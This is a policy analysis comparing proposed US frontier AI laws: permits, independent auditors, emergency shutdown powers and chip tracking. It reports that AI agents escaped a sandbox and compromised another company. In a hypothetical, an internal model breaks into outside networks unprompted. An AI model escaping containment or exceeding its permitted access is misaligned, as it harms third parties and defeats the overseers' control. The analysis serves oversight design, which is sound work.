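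The agency should measure changes from the last version it reviewed. Otherwise, a developer could increase compute by 47 percent through five updates of 8 percent each without crossing the 10 percent limit. The FRONTIER Act's cumulative compute count follows the same principle.

### What CAIP kept in 2025

The Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill is much simpler. The center describes only one of the four permits, the one for deployment, which now depends on an independent audit. Minimum standards for data centers replace the old hardware permit and cover the same subjects: physical security, cybersecurity and checks on customers.

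The start-up in the first example would no longer have to stop training in the fourth month, because it spends far less than $1 billion and would not need a permit. A large developer would apply once per release instead of seeking separate permission for its chips, training and weights. The agency would start its review from an audit instead of the developer's own account.

But the government would see the model later. A developer could spend more than $1 billion on training before learning that it couldn't deploy the model, and the agency could find it harder to refuse after so much spending. Like any deployment-only license, the bill's license also leaves a gap before deployment. Data center standards reduce the risk of theft in that period, but they don't give the agency information about what the model can do. A drafter starting from the 2025 bill could partly close this gap by restoring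 the 2024 bill's registration and tests during training, without bringing back the training permit.

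## Choosing who checks a developer's safety claims

CAIP's 2025 bill combines private auditors with a government permit. A regulator could instead use its own staff to test models and inspect companies. It could also share the work with independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the government licenses to assess developers' safety practices.

Published safety reports can't replace an outside check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers have good reasons to keep many safety details confidential, and that most readers couldn't interpret them anyway. It also cites the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting a company certify too much of its own work.

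### Following a framework and having a good one

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to spend two days before each release testing whether the model can break into computer networks, and to delay the release if the model succeeds in more than half of its attempts. An auditor can check compliance by reading test logs and interviewing staff. Judging whether the promise is adequate is harder. Even if the company keeps its promise, two days may be too short to discover what the model can do, and a model that succeeds 40 percent of the time may already be too dangerous to release.

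ARI calls these jobs compliance assurance and adequacy assurance. Its blueprint would let private firms help with compliance but would never delegate adequacy judgments, because they inform the next round of federal standards. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed private firms would judge adequacy, which is the biggest difference between the two proposals.

Illinois has enacted a law that will require large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its rules on safety frameworks, starting on 1 January 2028 (DLA Piper, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes independent verification as a significant new requirement, since earlier laws in California and New York mostly rely on developers' own disclosures.

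### CAIP: a private audit, then a permit

Under the Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill, private auditors certify that a developer's safeguards are sufficient to prevent catastrophe. They can't approve a release alone, because the Frontier AI Administration reviews the audit before it grants a permit.

How much the second review adds depends on whether officials do any testing themselves. Suppose auditors miss two out of ten dangerous models. If the agency runs its own tests and catches one of those two, only one gets through. If officials only read the auditors' reports, they will probably miss both, and the permit will add delay but little safety.

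CAIP's announcement leaves open who chooses the auditor, who pays, and what the auditor may see. A drafter who borrows the design has to settle these three questions, and should give the agency access to the model as well as the audit.

### ARI: government examiners first

The ARI blueprint begins with federal minimum standards, so that examiners have something to judge a framework against. Every framework would have to cover five areas of risk:

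- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive cyber capability
- automated AI research and development
- harmful manipulation
- autonomy, including loss of control

For each area, the developer would explain how it tests for the risk, why those tests are sufficient, which results would trigger a response, and when it would notify federal authorities. The regulator would revise the standards on a fixed cycle, using developers' practices, CAISI's analysis and independent research. It could relax a technical requirement if safety science advanced but could not reduce the public's margin of safety.

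Examinations would then develop in three phases.

1. The government conducts every examination. Evaluation teams test the models, while a standing team inspects each company's practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks.
2. In each risk area, both the government and an accredited IVO examine the developer. The developer chooses the IVO.
3. Two IVOs examine the developer in each area. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

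Only compliance work can move to the later phases, and only in areas where a designated official certifies that enough private capacity exists. Cyber testing could therefore reach phase three while examinations for loss of control remained in phase one. The government would conduct some examinations in every area and phase, inspect the IVOs' work, and settle differences between examiners.

ARI expects the government to need private help because of the volume of work, but phase two would not reduce the government's workload. With five developers and five risk areas, phase one requires 25 examinations per cycle. Phase two requires 50, and the government still does 25 of them while also supervising the IVOs. Its workload falls only in phase three. A drafter should therefore budget for more agency work in phase two. In return, officials can compare each IVO's findings with their own before relying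 on that IVO.

### The FRONTIER Act: private assessment of the largest developers

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives separates compliance from adequacy by company size. Every large developer would need an annual compliance audit. The auditor wouldn't need a federal license but would have to show competence, including experience with frontier safety experts. The lead auditor would have to sign a report that describes any material departures from the framework and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

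Only very large developers would also need an IVO to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. An organization seeking a license would submit its proposed methods to the new Under Secretary, who would have to find them adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Once a developer had hired the IVO, the process would run as follows:

1. The IVO reports at least every six months, sending its findings to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
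2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do about any recommended corrections.
3. Within seven more days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes the opinion.

If new information shows that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, the IVO must report this within seven days. If it determines that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can consider an emergency order.

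The IVO measures safeguards against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. A model can pass this test without safeguards that are worth far more than they cost. Suppose a model will bring $300 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $2 trillion in harm. If the assessor simply multiplies the harm by its probability, the expected harm is $20 billion and the model passes. It would pass even without a $100 million safeguard that would halve the risk and so prevent $10 billion of expected harm.

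Under this definition, a more useful model is allowed to be more dangerous. The definition also requires safety specialists to forecast economic benefits, which is a different skill. The Under Secretary could tighten the test somewhat through the minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments. A drafter could instead require every safeguard that costs much less than the harm it is expected to prevent.

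The June discussion draft of the Great American AI Act had a simpler structure. CAISI would license IVOs to check both compliance and adequacy at every developer with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. The commentary *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* says the threshold is based on annual revenue and the audits would be semiannual.

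The July bill requires audits of more companies than the draft did, but fewer would have the adequacy of their safety measures assessed. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue and $4 billion in AI spending over three years would have needed a licensed IVO under the draft, but needs only the compliance audit under the July bill. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over the same period would not have been audited under the draft, but the July bill requires an audit every year. The Cato Institute notes that the draft also provided for a government body of technical experts to validate the private audits' results. The July bill leaves CAISI out, so the Under Secretary would have to find that expertise elsewhere.

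### Access, disagreements and internal use

| | CAIP 2025 | ARI | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | Open in CAIP's announcement | The government at first; later the developer and the government each choose one | The developer |
| Who pays | Open in CAIP's announcement | Developers pay IVOs through a fund the regulator runs | The developer, directly |
| What the auditor sees | Open in CAIP's announcement | Models and safety practices | Unredacted documents, records, staff and systems |
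| If auditor and agency disagree | The agency can demand more safeguards | The government decides | The agency can order another assessment |
| Internal use of models | Not mentioned; the permit covers deployment | Covered | Covered |

The FRONTIER Act's access rules are much stronger than current practice. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators could only send a model prompts and read its answers, as an ordinary customer can. These evaluators can't see test results the company chose not to publish, or tell whether the company trained the model on their questions.

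Industry groups object to wider access. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes NetChoice, a tech trade group, warning that the June draft's audits could put trade secrets at risk. The July bill lets developers require confidentiality and impose security rules, which in a compliance audit can include a ban on taking notes or copies. An IVO has more protection because the rules imposed on it must be narrowly tailored and its report must describe any material limits on its access. A drafter could also let auditors draw an unfavorable conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason, a practice Brundage and colleagues take from financial auditing.

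The FRONTIER Act is weakest when an IVO finds a serious problem that isn't an imminent catastrophe. If the IVO's signed opinion is that the developer's planned corrections are inadequate, the opinion goes to the Under Secretary but doesn't stop the model's release. The assessment section lists penalties for failing to hire an IVO, give it access, respond to it or publish its report, but none for safeguards that the IVO considers inadequate. The Under Secretary's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might fill the gap, though the phrase could also refer to failings by the IVO itself. The statute should specify who can order a correction and by when.

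If the IVO is satisfied but officials are worried, the Under Secretary can order a new assessment to reproduce the findings. The agency would still depend on private assessors unless it had its own testers.

ARI's blueprint is much stricter. It would require frameworks to include conditions for stopping work, such as a dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate. The developer would then halt further development or deployment until the dispute was resolved. The blueprint sets no deadline for resolving such disputes, so an examiner's objection could delay a release as long as a slow permit office could. A drafter who adopts this rule should add a time limit and a route to appeal.

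ARI's proposal and the FRONTIER Act both cover models that a company uses only internally. CAIP's announcement ties the audit to a deployment permit, so the 2025 bill would cover these models only if its definition of deployment includes internal use.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

Financial auditing has long had trouble with auditors who depend on the companies they check. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose accounting frauds went undetected for years, as examples of what happens when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to set standards for auditors of public companies and inspect their work, but conflicts of interest have continued.

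The FRONTIER Act bars a developer and its compliance auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars payment that depends on the audit's result. It leaves conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to later rulemaking. Brundage and colleagues consider a ban on result-based payment necessary but insufficient, because an auditor may still fear losing next year's contract. They wanted progress by the end of 2026 toward payment models that don't make auditors depend on the companies they audit.

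ARI's fund addresses part of the problem, since the developer no longer pays the IVO directly. But a developer that can choose a different IVO next time can still influence the current one. ARI therefore adds mandatory rotation, limits on staff moving between IVOs and developers, and the government-assigned examiner in phase three. If that examiner's findings differ markedly from those of the IVO the developer chose, the regulator reviews both.

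ARI would also cap the share of an IVO's revenue that can come from one developer. Brundage and colleagues report that the usual warning level in other fields is 10 or 15 percent. An IVO that earned equal fees from five frontier developers and had no other clients would get 20 percent of its revenue from each. It would need seven such clients to bring each share below 15 percent, and ten to bring it down to 10 percent. There aren't that many very large developers, so IVOs would need other kinds of work or the law would need a higher cap. ARI proposes adjusting the cap to the size of the market.

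King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, is more optimistic about competition. He expects IVOs to build reputations for good work, since no developer wants an assessor known for being slow, incompetent or expensive, and Commerce can revoke the license of an IVO that does biased or shoddy work. But developers want speed and low prices, so competition for their business does little to reward an IVO for finding problems. Most of the pressure to be strict has to come from the threat of losing the license.

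The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer didn't make. This gives IVOs a reason to report problems, and perhaps also to protect themselves by recommending more corrections than necessary.

The bill weakens the pressure by making licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. The only exception is for deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the IVO model, praises the bill, though the immunity fits poorly with its stated aim of making verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. ARI would relax IVOs' liability only while the government was examining the same risk area, and would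 reduce the protection as officials came to rely on the private findings.

The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to be strict even though the developer is its customer. But an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit, so for the largest catastrophes insurance has the same weakness as suing a company with limited assets.

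### Whether enough auditors exist

Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier auditing as they define it did not yet exist. Outside assessment was voluntary, mostly involved a few developers, and concentrated on models while largely ignoring how companies made safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they describe as the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. One of the few early examples is a review by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The top two levels, which would include ruling out serious deception by the company, are not yet feasible.

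In August, ARI wrote that there was still no healthy IVO market. California legislators had anticipated the shortage a year earlier. A version of the state's SB 53 would have delayed audits until 2030 to give a "nascent industry" time to grow, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025).

Demand is now arriving sooner than that, because the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors and the Illinois requirement begins in 2028. The Institute for Law and AI reports that Connecticut has also created a pilot program that can approve up to five IVOs. Guaranteed demand should attract new firms, but it can't quickly produce people with the right experience.

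The people best qualified to check a developer's claims often have a conflict of interest. King hopes that former engineers from major AI companies will join independent verification organizations (IVOs), but many of them still own shares in those companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest barring lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, while letting other specialists contribute if they disclose their holdings. A recent employee could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question. A stricter rule would prevent more conflicts of interest but might leave too few people to do the work.

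The FRONTIER Act allows for a shortage of IVOs by tying the assessment duty to the first license. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by late August. If the first IVO with room for a client were then licensed on 1 December, existing very large developers would have until 1 December 2028 to hire one, and the first regular report might not arrive until June 2029. If no qualified IVO ever got a license, the duty would never begin. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report on the market every year, but there would be no government examiners to make up for a shortage.

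The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same problem with a framework that OpenAI proposed, which also assumes a new market of assessors. There are only about five labs to assess, so the government might be able to do the work faster and more independently. ARI's design is safer on this point because it doesn't rely on a private market, though its agency would have to be able to hire enough examiners.

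### What private verification gains and loses

The case for private verifiers is partly about skill and speed. *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, calls IVOs "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Brundage and colleagues likewise think that governments will struggle to hire and keep enough experts, and that private auditing prevents any one institution from having too much power over AI. An official who wanted to punish a disfavored company couldn't simply delay its permit application. This protection is incomplete, since the same official might control the IVO's license.

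Developers also gain because they don't have to wait for approval. The IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* notes that the June draft relied on private audits after training and gave no agency a veto. The July bill adds the emergency power but still doesn't require routine approval before release.

As a result, a model may reach the public before anyone independent has judged it. Suppose an IVO gives a company a favorable report on 1 March, and the company releases a much more capable model the next day. The next regular report might not arrive until 1 September. The IVO could find a problem sooner through its continuing work, and the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment, but neither has to happen before release. The company would have to publish its own risk assessment by the release date.

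OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether to accept a veto over their deployments. The Institute for Security and Technology contrasts the frameworks they published eight days apart. Under OpenAI's, the evaluator can't block a deployment. Anthropic's, the later of the two, would let the government block or reverse deployments that failed its tests, in a system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's.

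A drafter who wants private verification without such a long gap could require an IVO's opinion on each new frontier model before release. If the opinion were favorable, the developer could release the model at once. If not, the agency would have a fixed period, such as 30 days, to test the model and decide whether to block it. Most releases would avoid a government queue, and a private firm would not make the final decision on a dangerous model. The agency would still need some expert testers, but they could focus on disputed cases and random checks of models the IVOs had approved.

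## Writing the emergency powers

Permit reviews and audits take weeks, while a model that is breaking into other people's computers can do damage in hours. The main blueprints therefore let officials stop a model first and argue about it afterward. An emergency clause has to specify who may act, what they must find, what they may order, how long the order lasts, who reviews it, and who pays if the order was a mistake.

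### Who may act, and on what finding

The FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, gives the emergency powers to one person, the Secretary of Commerce. Under Section 8, the Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need that official's agreement. ARI would limit the powers to senior officials in offices that the statute names, advised by technical staff. CAIP's 2024 bill splits them between the Administrator, who heads the new agency and can act alone for a limited time, and the president, who can declare an AI emergency.

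The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would act through the Department of Homeland Security instead. The department would consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026).

A single official can act quickly, but a Commerce Secretary is unlikely to be able to judge the technical evidence alone. The FRONTIER Act requires a technical assessment before a final order, but only if the Secretary has published relevant methods. A Secretary can therefore avoid the requirement by not publishing any. The statute should set a deadline for publishing these methods.

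Under the same bill, the Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which means a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the victims' share prices doesn't count as damage. The model must also be helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

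Suppose a model has broken into 40 companies and done $400,000 of damage at each, for a total of $16 million. At that rate, the attack would have to reach more than 2,500 companies to pass $1 billion. The Secretary can act before then, because a foreseeable and material risk is enough. But the finding then depends on a forecast of how far the attack will spread, and on whether thousands of break-ins count as one incident.

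The other blueprints set looser tests. ARI would require present or imminent "severe harm", which a statute would still have to define. According to Mowshowitz, CAIP's 2024 bill would let the president declare an emergency because of an AI-related national security risk. A loose test lets officials stop a small attack before it becomes a large one, but also a model they merely dislike. A drafter could keep the FRONTIER Act's numerical thresholds for long orders and allow orders of a few days for smaller attacks that are still spreading.

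### What officials may order

The emergency powers in Harris and colleagues' Gladstone plan include suspending licenses, requiring safety precautions and imposing a general moratorium on AI development. According to Mowshowitz's summary of CAIP's 2024 bill, officials could do all of this and also stop particular activities, seize model weights and limit access to hardware. A catch-all clause would allow any other action, consistent with the rest of the bill, that the Administrator "deems necessary to protect against an imminent major security risk".

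Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, wrote in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* that after a presidential declaration the Administrator could enforce these orders by seizing and destroying hardware and software, posting guards to remove people from buildings, and calling on the FBI and federal marshals.

Seizure may sometimes be necessary, because a fine won't stop the computers if a company ignores an order or if the people running the model are the danger. Destruction is much harder to justify in the first days because nobody can undo it. Destroying the only copy of the weights could also destroy the evidence of what went wrong. The word "deems" in the catch-all makes the Administrator the judge of what is necessary, so a company that challenged an unusual order might have little to argue in court.

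The FRONTIER Act has a shorter list of emergency powers. The Secretary may suspend or restrict a model's development, release, or internal use. An order can be narrow, for example by cutting off one group of users or allowing the model to run only without internet access. Every order must describe the dangerous conduct, give a timeline for compliance, and state what would have to happen for the Secretary to lift it. If the developer could fix the problem, the order must also explain how.

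By default, the order also covers modified copies of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. Otherwise, a company could fine-tune the suspended model slightly, rename it and keep using it. The order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them. It doesn't bind unconnected people who have already downloaded the weights, so it has little effect on a model that is already public.

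The FRONTIER Act has no general moratorium. Each order has to identify a developer and a model, so halting five companies would take five orders, each with its own basis. That requirement is sensible if one company has made a mistake, but it would be slow if somebody published a trick that made every leading model explain how to build a pathogen. A joint order for models with the same demonstrated flaw would cover that case without giving officials the power to halt a whole industry.

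Under ARI's proposal, officials could halt a model's development, internal use or release, order specific mitigations, and recall a model from service. They would use these powers only when existing safety standards were no longer adequate for a threat. In most cases, the developer's own framework would already set out the conditions for stopping.

Turning a model off can also be dangerous if hospitals or power companies depend on it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) handles this better than the blueprints do, because it lists graduated measures, including limits on users' access or computing power, disabling one capability, and full shutdown. Operations that depend on the model could move to a backup system or an earlier version. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that developers would also have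 to keep the technical ability to stop a model. Any emergency clause needs that duty, because a company can't carry out a shutdown order if it has never built a way to stop the model.

### How long an order lasts

Chilson wrote that CAIP's 2024 bill would let the Administrator shut down the entire frontier AI industry for six months on his own authority. In a letter to the editor, Green-Lowe accused Chilson of inflating the period, writing that the limit was two months without presidential approval. Mowshowitz wrote that the president's emergency declaration could last up to a year and that anything longer would require Congress.

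These periods form three stages. The Administrator can act alone for about 60 days, the president can keep the powers in force for up to a year, and only Congress can extend them further. Chilson's six months might be the limit for an order the president has approved, but then the Administrator would not be acting alone for all of it. Green-Lowe's group wrote the bill, so his figure is the better one to plan with, although he also had a reason to make the power sound modest. Anyone who borrows the clause should check the number and settle whether the Administrator's 60 days count toward the president's year. If they don't, the powers could last about 14 months before Congress had to vote.

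Under the National Emergencies Act, a declaration ends after a year unless the president renews it, which presidents routinely do, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. CAIP's bill is stricter because the president couldn't renew an emergency alone. The ARTICLE ONE Act, a bipartisan reform bill, would end a declaration after 30 days unless both chambers voted to continue it, according to Protect Democracy's *Presidential emergency powers, explained*. Applying the 30-day rule to CAIP's bill would cut the longest period without a vote from about 14 months to about three.

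The FRONTIER Act sets shorter periods but allows repeated renewals. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before making the full written finding, and it lasts no more than 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for 90 days at a time, any number of times, if each renewal has a new finding based on the current facts. Congress gets a copy of every order within three days but never has to approve one. The Secretary could therefore keep a model switched off for longer than the year that CAIP's proposal allows the president without a vote in Congress.

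When a provisional order lapses, the bill bars the Secretary from issuing another against substantially the same activity unless the facts are materially different.

Under ARI's proposal, an emergency order takes effect at once and lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. The order stays in force while the court considers the request, but lapses if the court hasn't ruled within a fixed period. ARI doesn't specify that period or the length of the extension, and a statute must set both.

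### Hearings and courts

A developer that receives a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act has ten days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the application to hold it and decide. The developer can see all the information the Secretary relied on. The Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the bill doesn't define "adequate". The Secretary can also choose the hearing officer, so the developer is partly asking the department to reconsider its own decision.

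The developer should apply early. If it applies on day 10, the decision is due by day 40, and the provisional order runs until day 45 unless a final order replaces it. If it applies on day 1, the decision is due by day 31. The provisional order then lapses seven days after the decision, on day 38 at the latest.

Missing the deadline hurts the Secretary's case and helps the developer, because the Secretary can't issue a final order until the hearing is decided, the provisional order lapses on day 45, and the ban on repeat orders then applies. Under CAIP's permit process, by contrast, a developer has to keep waiting if the decision on its application is late. The difference makes sense because an emergency order interrupts work that was lawful the day before. Still, a dangerous model could come back into use because a hearing officer fell ill. Letting a judge grant one short extension would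 prevent that.

No court can review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. After the final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within ten days. The order stays in force during the lawsuit unless the court suspends it.

ARI's proposal requires the government, rather than the developer, to go to court. Officials must file within three days, and the court must find substantial evidence of severe harm. If the court is slow, the order under ARI's proposal eventually lapses and the public bears the risk, whereas the final order under the FRONTIER Act continues and the developer bears the burden until the order expires.

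ARI's approach protects companies better, but three days is a short time to investigate a cyberattack. Investigators may still be copying server logs when the government has to file. If the judge then applied the full evidence test, the government could lose a case about a real danger. A statute could require reasonable grounds at the first ruling and substantial evidence two or three weeks later, when both sides have had time to examine the model.

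### Who pays for a mistake

Harris and colleagues would let people who suffered economic losses from an emergency measure claim compensation later. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill similarly provides for "compensating innocent parties". Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has no compensation clause. Even a company targeted by an action outside the section's rules can only ask a court to declare the action unlawful or stop it.

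"Innocent" needs a careful definition. The customers of a suspended model are clearly innocent, and so is a cloud company whose chips the government has seized. The developer is a harder case because it owned the model that seemed dangerous, though it may have done nothing wrong. If a statute provides compensation only when officials acted unreasonably, a developer harmed by a reasonable mistake gets nothing. But compensating developers every time a danger fails to appear may mean paying companies whose models were dangerous and did no harm only because the order worked.

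A workable rule might require the government to compensate a developer for its direct losses when a later review finds that its model did not pose the danger described in the order and that the developer had not caused the false impression. Customers could claim compensation even when the danger was real, and the government could recover that money from a developer at fault.

Congress should pay developers' claims from general federal funds rather than the agency's own budget. If a moratorium cost five developers $20 million a day each, sixty days would cost $6 billion, far more than any new agency could pay. An Administrator who knew that a mistake would bankrupt the agency might hesitate during a real emergency. Using general funds would also force Congress to notice how often officials had been wrong.

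### A model attacks from inside a company

Suppose a company uses a new model only internally, to write software. Engineers at a hospital chain trace an attack on their computers to the company's data center. The model has been breaking into outside networks without anyone asking it to. The company thinks it can fix the problem while the model keeps running, but officials disagree.

In a similar incident in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment for running them, and compromised Hugging Face, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch bill days after OpenAI disclosed the incident.

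The table assumes that officials act at hour 0 and continue to believe the model is dangerous. It uses Green-Lowe's figure of two months for CAIP's 2024 bill and also for the Gladstone plan, since no closer timeline is available. For the FRONTIER Act, it assumes that the developer applies for a hearing on day 10, loses on day 40, and gets a final order on day 45.

| Time | CAIP 2024 | ARI | FRONTIER Act |
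|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The Administrator orders a stop | A named senior official orders a stop | The Secretary serves a provisional order |
| Day 3 | The stop continues | The company can restart unless the government has gone to court | The stop continues, and Congress has a copy of the order |
| Day 45 | The stop continues | The company can restart unless a court has extended the order or still has time to rule | The company could restart, but the final order prevents it |
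| Day 60 | The company can restart unless the president has acted | It depends on the length of the court's extension | The final order is in force |
| Day 90 | The president's declaration is in force | Same | The final order is in force until day 135 |
| One year | The declaration is at or near its limit, and Congress must vote to go further | Same | The third renewal is in force until day 405 |

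Under CAIP's bill, the company can restart only if the Administrator or the president relents or a deadline passes. Under ARI's, it can restart as soon as a judge refuses the extension. The FRONTIER Act gives the company more ways to resume work. The Secretary must lift the order if the company meets the conditions written into it or if the danger has passed, and has 14 days to answer a request to lift it. If the company disconnected the model from the internet and applied on day 2, it would have an answer by day 16. The Secretary could also allow part of the work to resume, for instance on an isolated network.

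The model has never been released, so whether officials could act depends on each proposal's wording. ARI's proposal and the FRONTIER Act expressly cover internal use. CAIP's 2024 bill would let officials stop actions related to frontier AI, which is probably broad enough to include this model. The Kill Switch bill might not cover it. That bill applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model that cost more than $100 million to train, and it would let Homeland Security act when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm. An unreleased model earns nothing from customers, and a court might not consider it deployed. The bill also excludes structured testing, so a company could argue that it doesn't cover an attack that began during a test.

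### A false alarm

Now suppose the model played no part in the attack. A hacker stole an employee's password and sent the attack through the company's servers, and the company can prove this on day 5. The company loses $3 million each day the model is off.

Under ARI's blueprint, the government goes to court on day 3, before it has seen the proof. If the judge rules for the company on day 10, the shutdown will have cost $30 million. A later ruling could make the shutdown cost much more, depending on the number Congress fills in where the blueprint leaves a blank.

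Under the FRONTIER Act, the company asks the Secretary on day 5 to lift the provisional order and gets an answer by day 19. If the Secretary agrees, the company loses up to $57 million. If the Secretary wrongly refuses, the company gets a decision by day 35 on the hearing application it also filed on day 5. Even if the company wins, the order could stay in place for another week, until day 42, bringing the total loss to $126 million. A drafter should make the order end on the day the company wins.

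The company then could not get the provisional order reviewed in an ordinary lawsuit, because the Secretary never issued a final one. Congress would know about the order, but the public might not, since the bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones. Publishing a redacted version of each provisional order when it ended would make it harder to hide a series of bad ones.

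Under CAIP's 2024 bill, the loss reaches $180 million if the Administrator refuses to admit the mistake for 60 days. CAIP's later promise of compensation would help if the company counts as an innocent party.

The false alarm costs everyone less if officials order the least drastic measure that would work. Cutting the model's internet connection might have stopped a real attack while letting most of the company's work continue. If that reduced the daily loss to $500,000, the 42-day mistake would cost only $21 million. None of the blueprints clearly requires officials to try the narrower measure first, although the FRONTIER Act allows it. A statute should require officials to explain in writing why a narrower order wouldn't be enough.

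### Abuse, with and without a statute

Chilson called the emergency powers in CAIP's 2024 bill dictatorial. An official who can stop a company without first proving anything to a judge can also threaten to do so. For a company about to release a product, a 45-day suspension might be enough punishment even if the government never defended it in court. The risk is greater when a bill allows vague findings, general moratoriums and catch-all powers, as CAIP's does.

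Mowshowitz dislikes states of emergency too, but he asks what critics expect a president to do about an AI system that poses an imminent threat to the country. He does not consider waiting for Congress to pass a law a serious answer. He thinks the government can already, in practice, shut such a project down, and that it is worse for a president to use emergency powers while calling them something else.

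Events in 2026 support his view of what presidents will do. The Commerce Department's export controls of 12 June kept Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models off the market for 19 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The government needed no AI emergency law to impose them. The measure banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, and the Brennan Center called it chaotic. The Center for American Progress sees it as an implicit threat to every future frontier model. ARI's blueprint goes further and says the administration regularly prevents releases based on unspecified criteria.

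The same events also show how much abuse is possible, and a new statute won't reduce it if officials can ignore the statute and keep using their old powers. Mowshowitz's reply is therefore a better argument for the FRONTIER Act than for the bill he was defending. The act's Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and any action that broke this rule would be unenforceable. The government could act fast under Section 8, but it would be subject to deadlines, a hearing and eventual review by a judge.

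The exclusivity clause has a large gap because it depends on the government's reason for acting. Section 8 would not apply if officials restricted a model to protect a trade secret, to keep technology from a foreign rival, or to address a danger they described as serious but less than catastrophic. They could then use any other law that gave them the power, without the 45-day limit or the hearing, so they would have more freedom to act against a lesser danger than a catastrophic one.

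A broader clause could cover any federal action that stops the general use of a frontier model because of what the model can do, whatever reason officials give. It would need exceptions for ordinary criminal investigations and for the government's choice of its own suppliers. Export controls are more difficult, because a complete exception would allow a repeat of the June episode, but leaving them fully covered would stop the government from keeping a dangerous model away from a hostile state. Congress could let export controls take effect immediately but give the developer the section 8 hearing whenever the controls forced it to withdraw a model from Americans as well.

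The clause also conflicts with the Kill Switch bill, because it would bar any other law from authorizing an action on these grounds unless that law expressly referred to section 8. If Congress passed both bills without adding that reference, the FRONTIER Act might cancel much of Homeland Security's new power to order a shutdown. A company ordered to shut down in an emergency would probably challenge the order on that basis.

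## Detecting and punishing violations

Officials can stop a dangerous model only if they know it exists, and a company that trains one unlawfully won't tell them. Under the blueprints, officials would therefore seek evidence in chip records, cloud companies' customer files and accident reports, and from employees willing to talk.

### Tracking the chips

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would have its new agency track high-performance AI hardware. Mowshowitz supported the monitoring but wanted the bill to specify which hardware counts. The bill would let the Administrator update the definitions of a high-performance chip and a major cluster as the technology changed.

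A registry records where chips are, not what they are doing, but it makes it harder for owners to lie about how they use them. Suppose a registered data center has 20,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would occupy all of them for about 145 days. If the owner claims to have rented the chips to small businesses during that time, inspectors can ask for the customer records.

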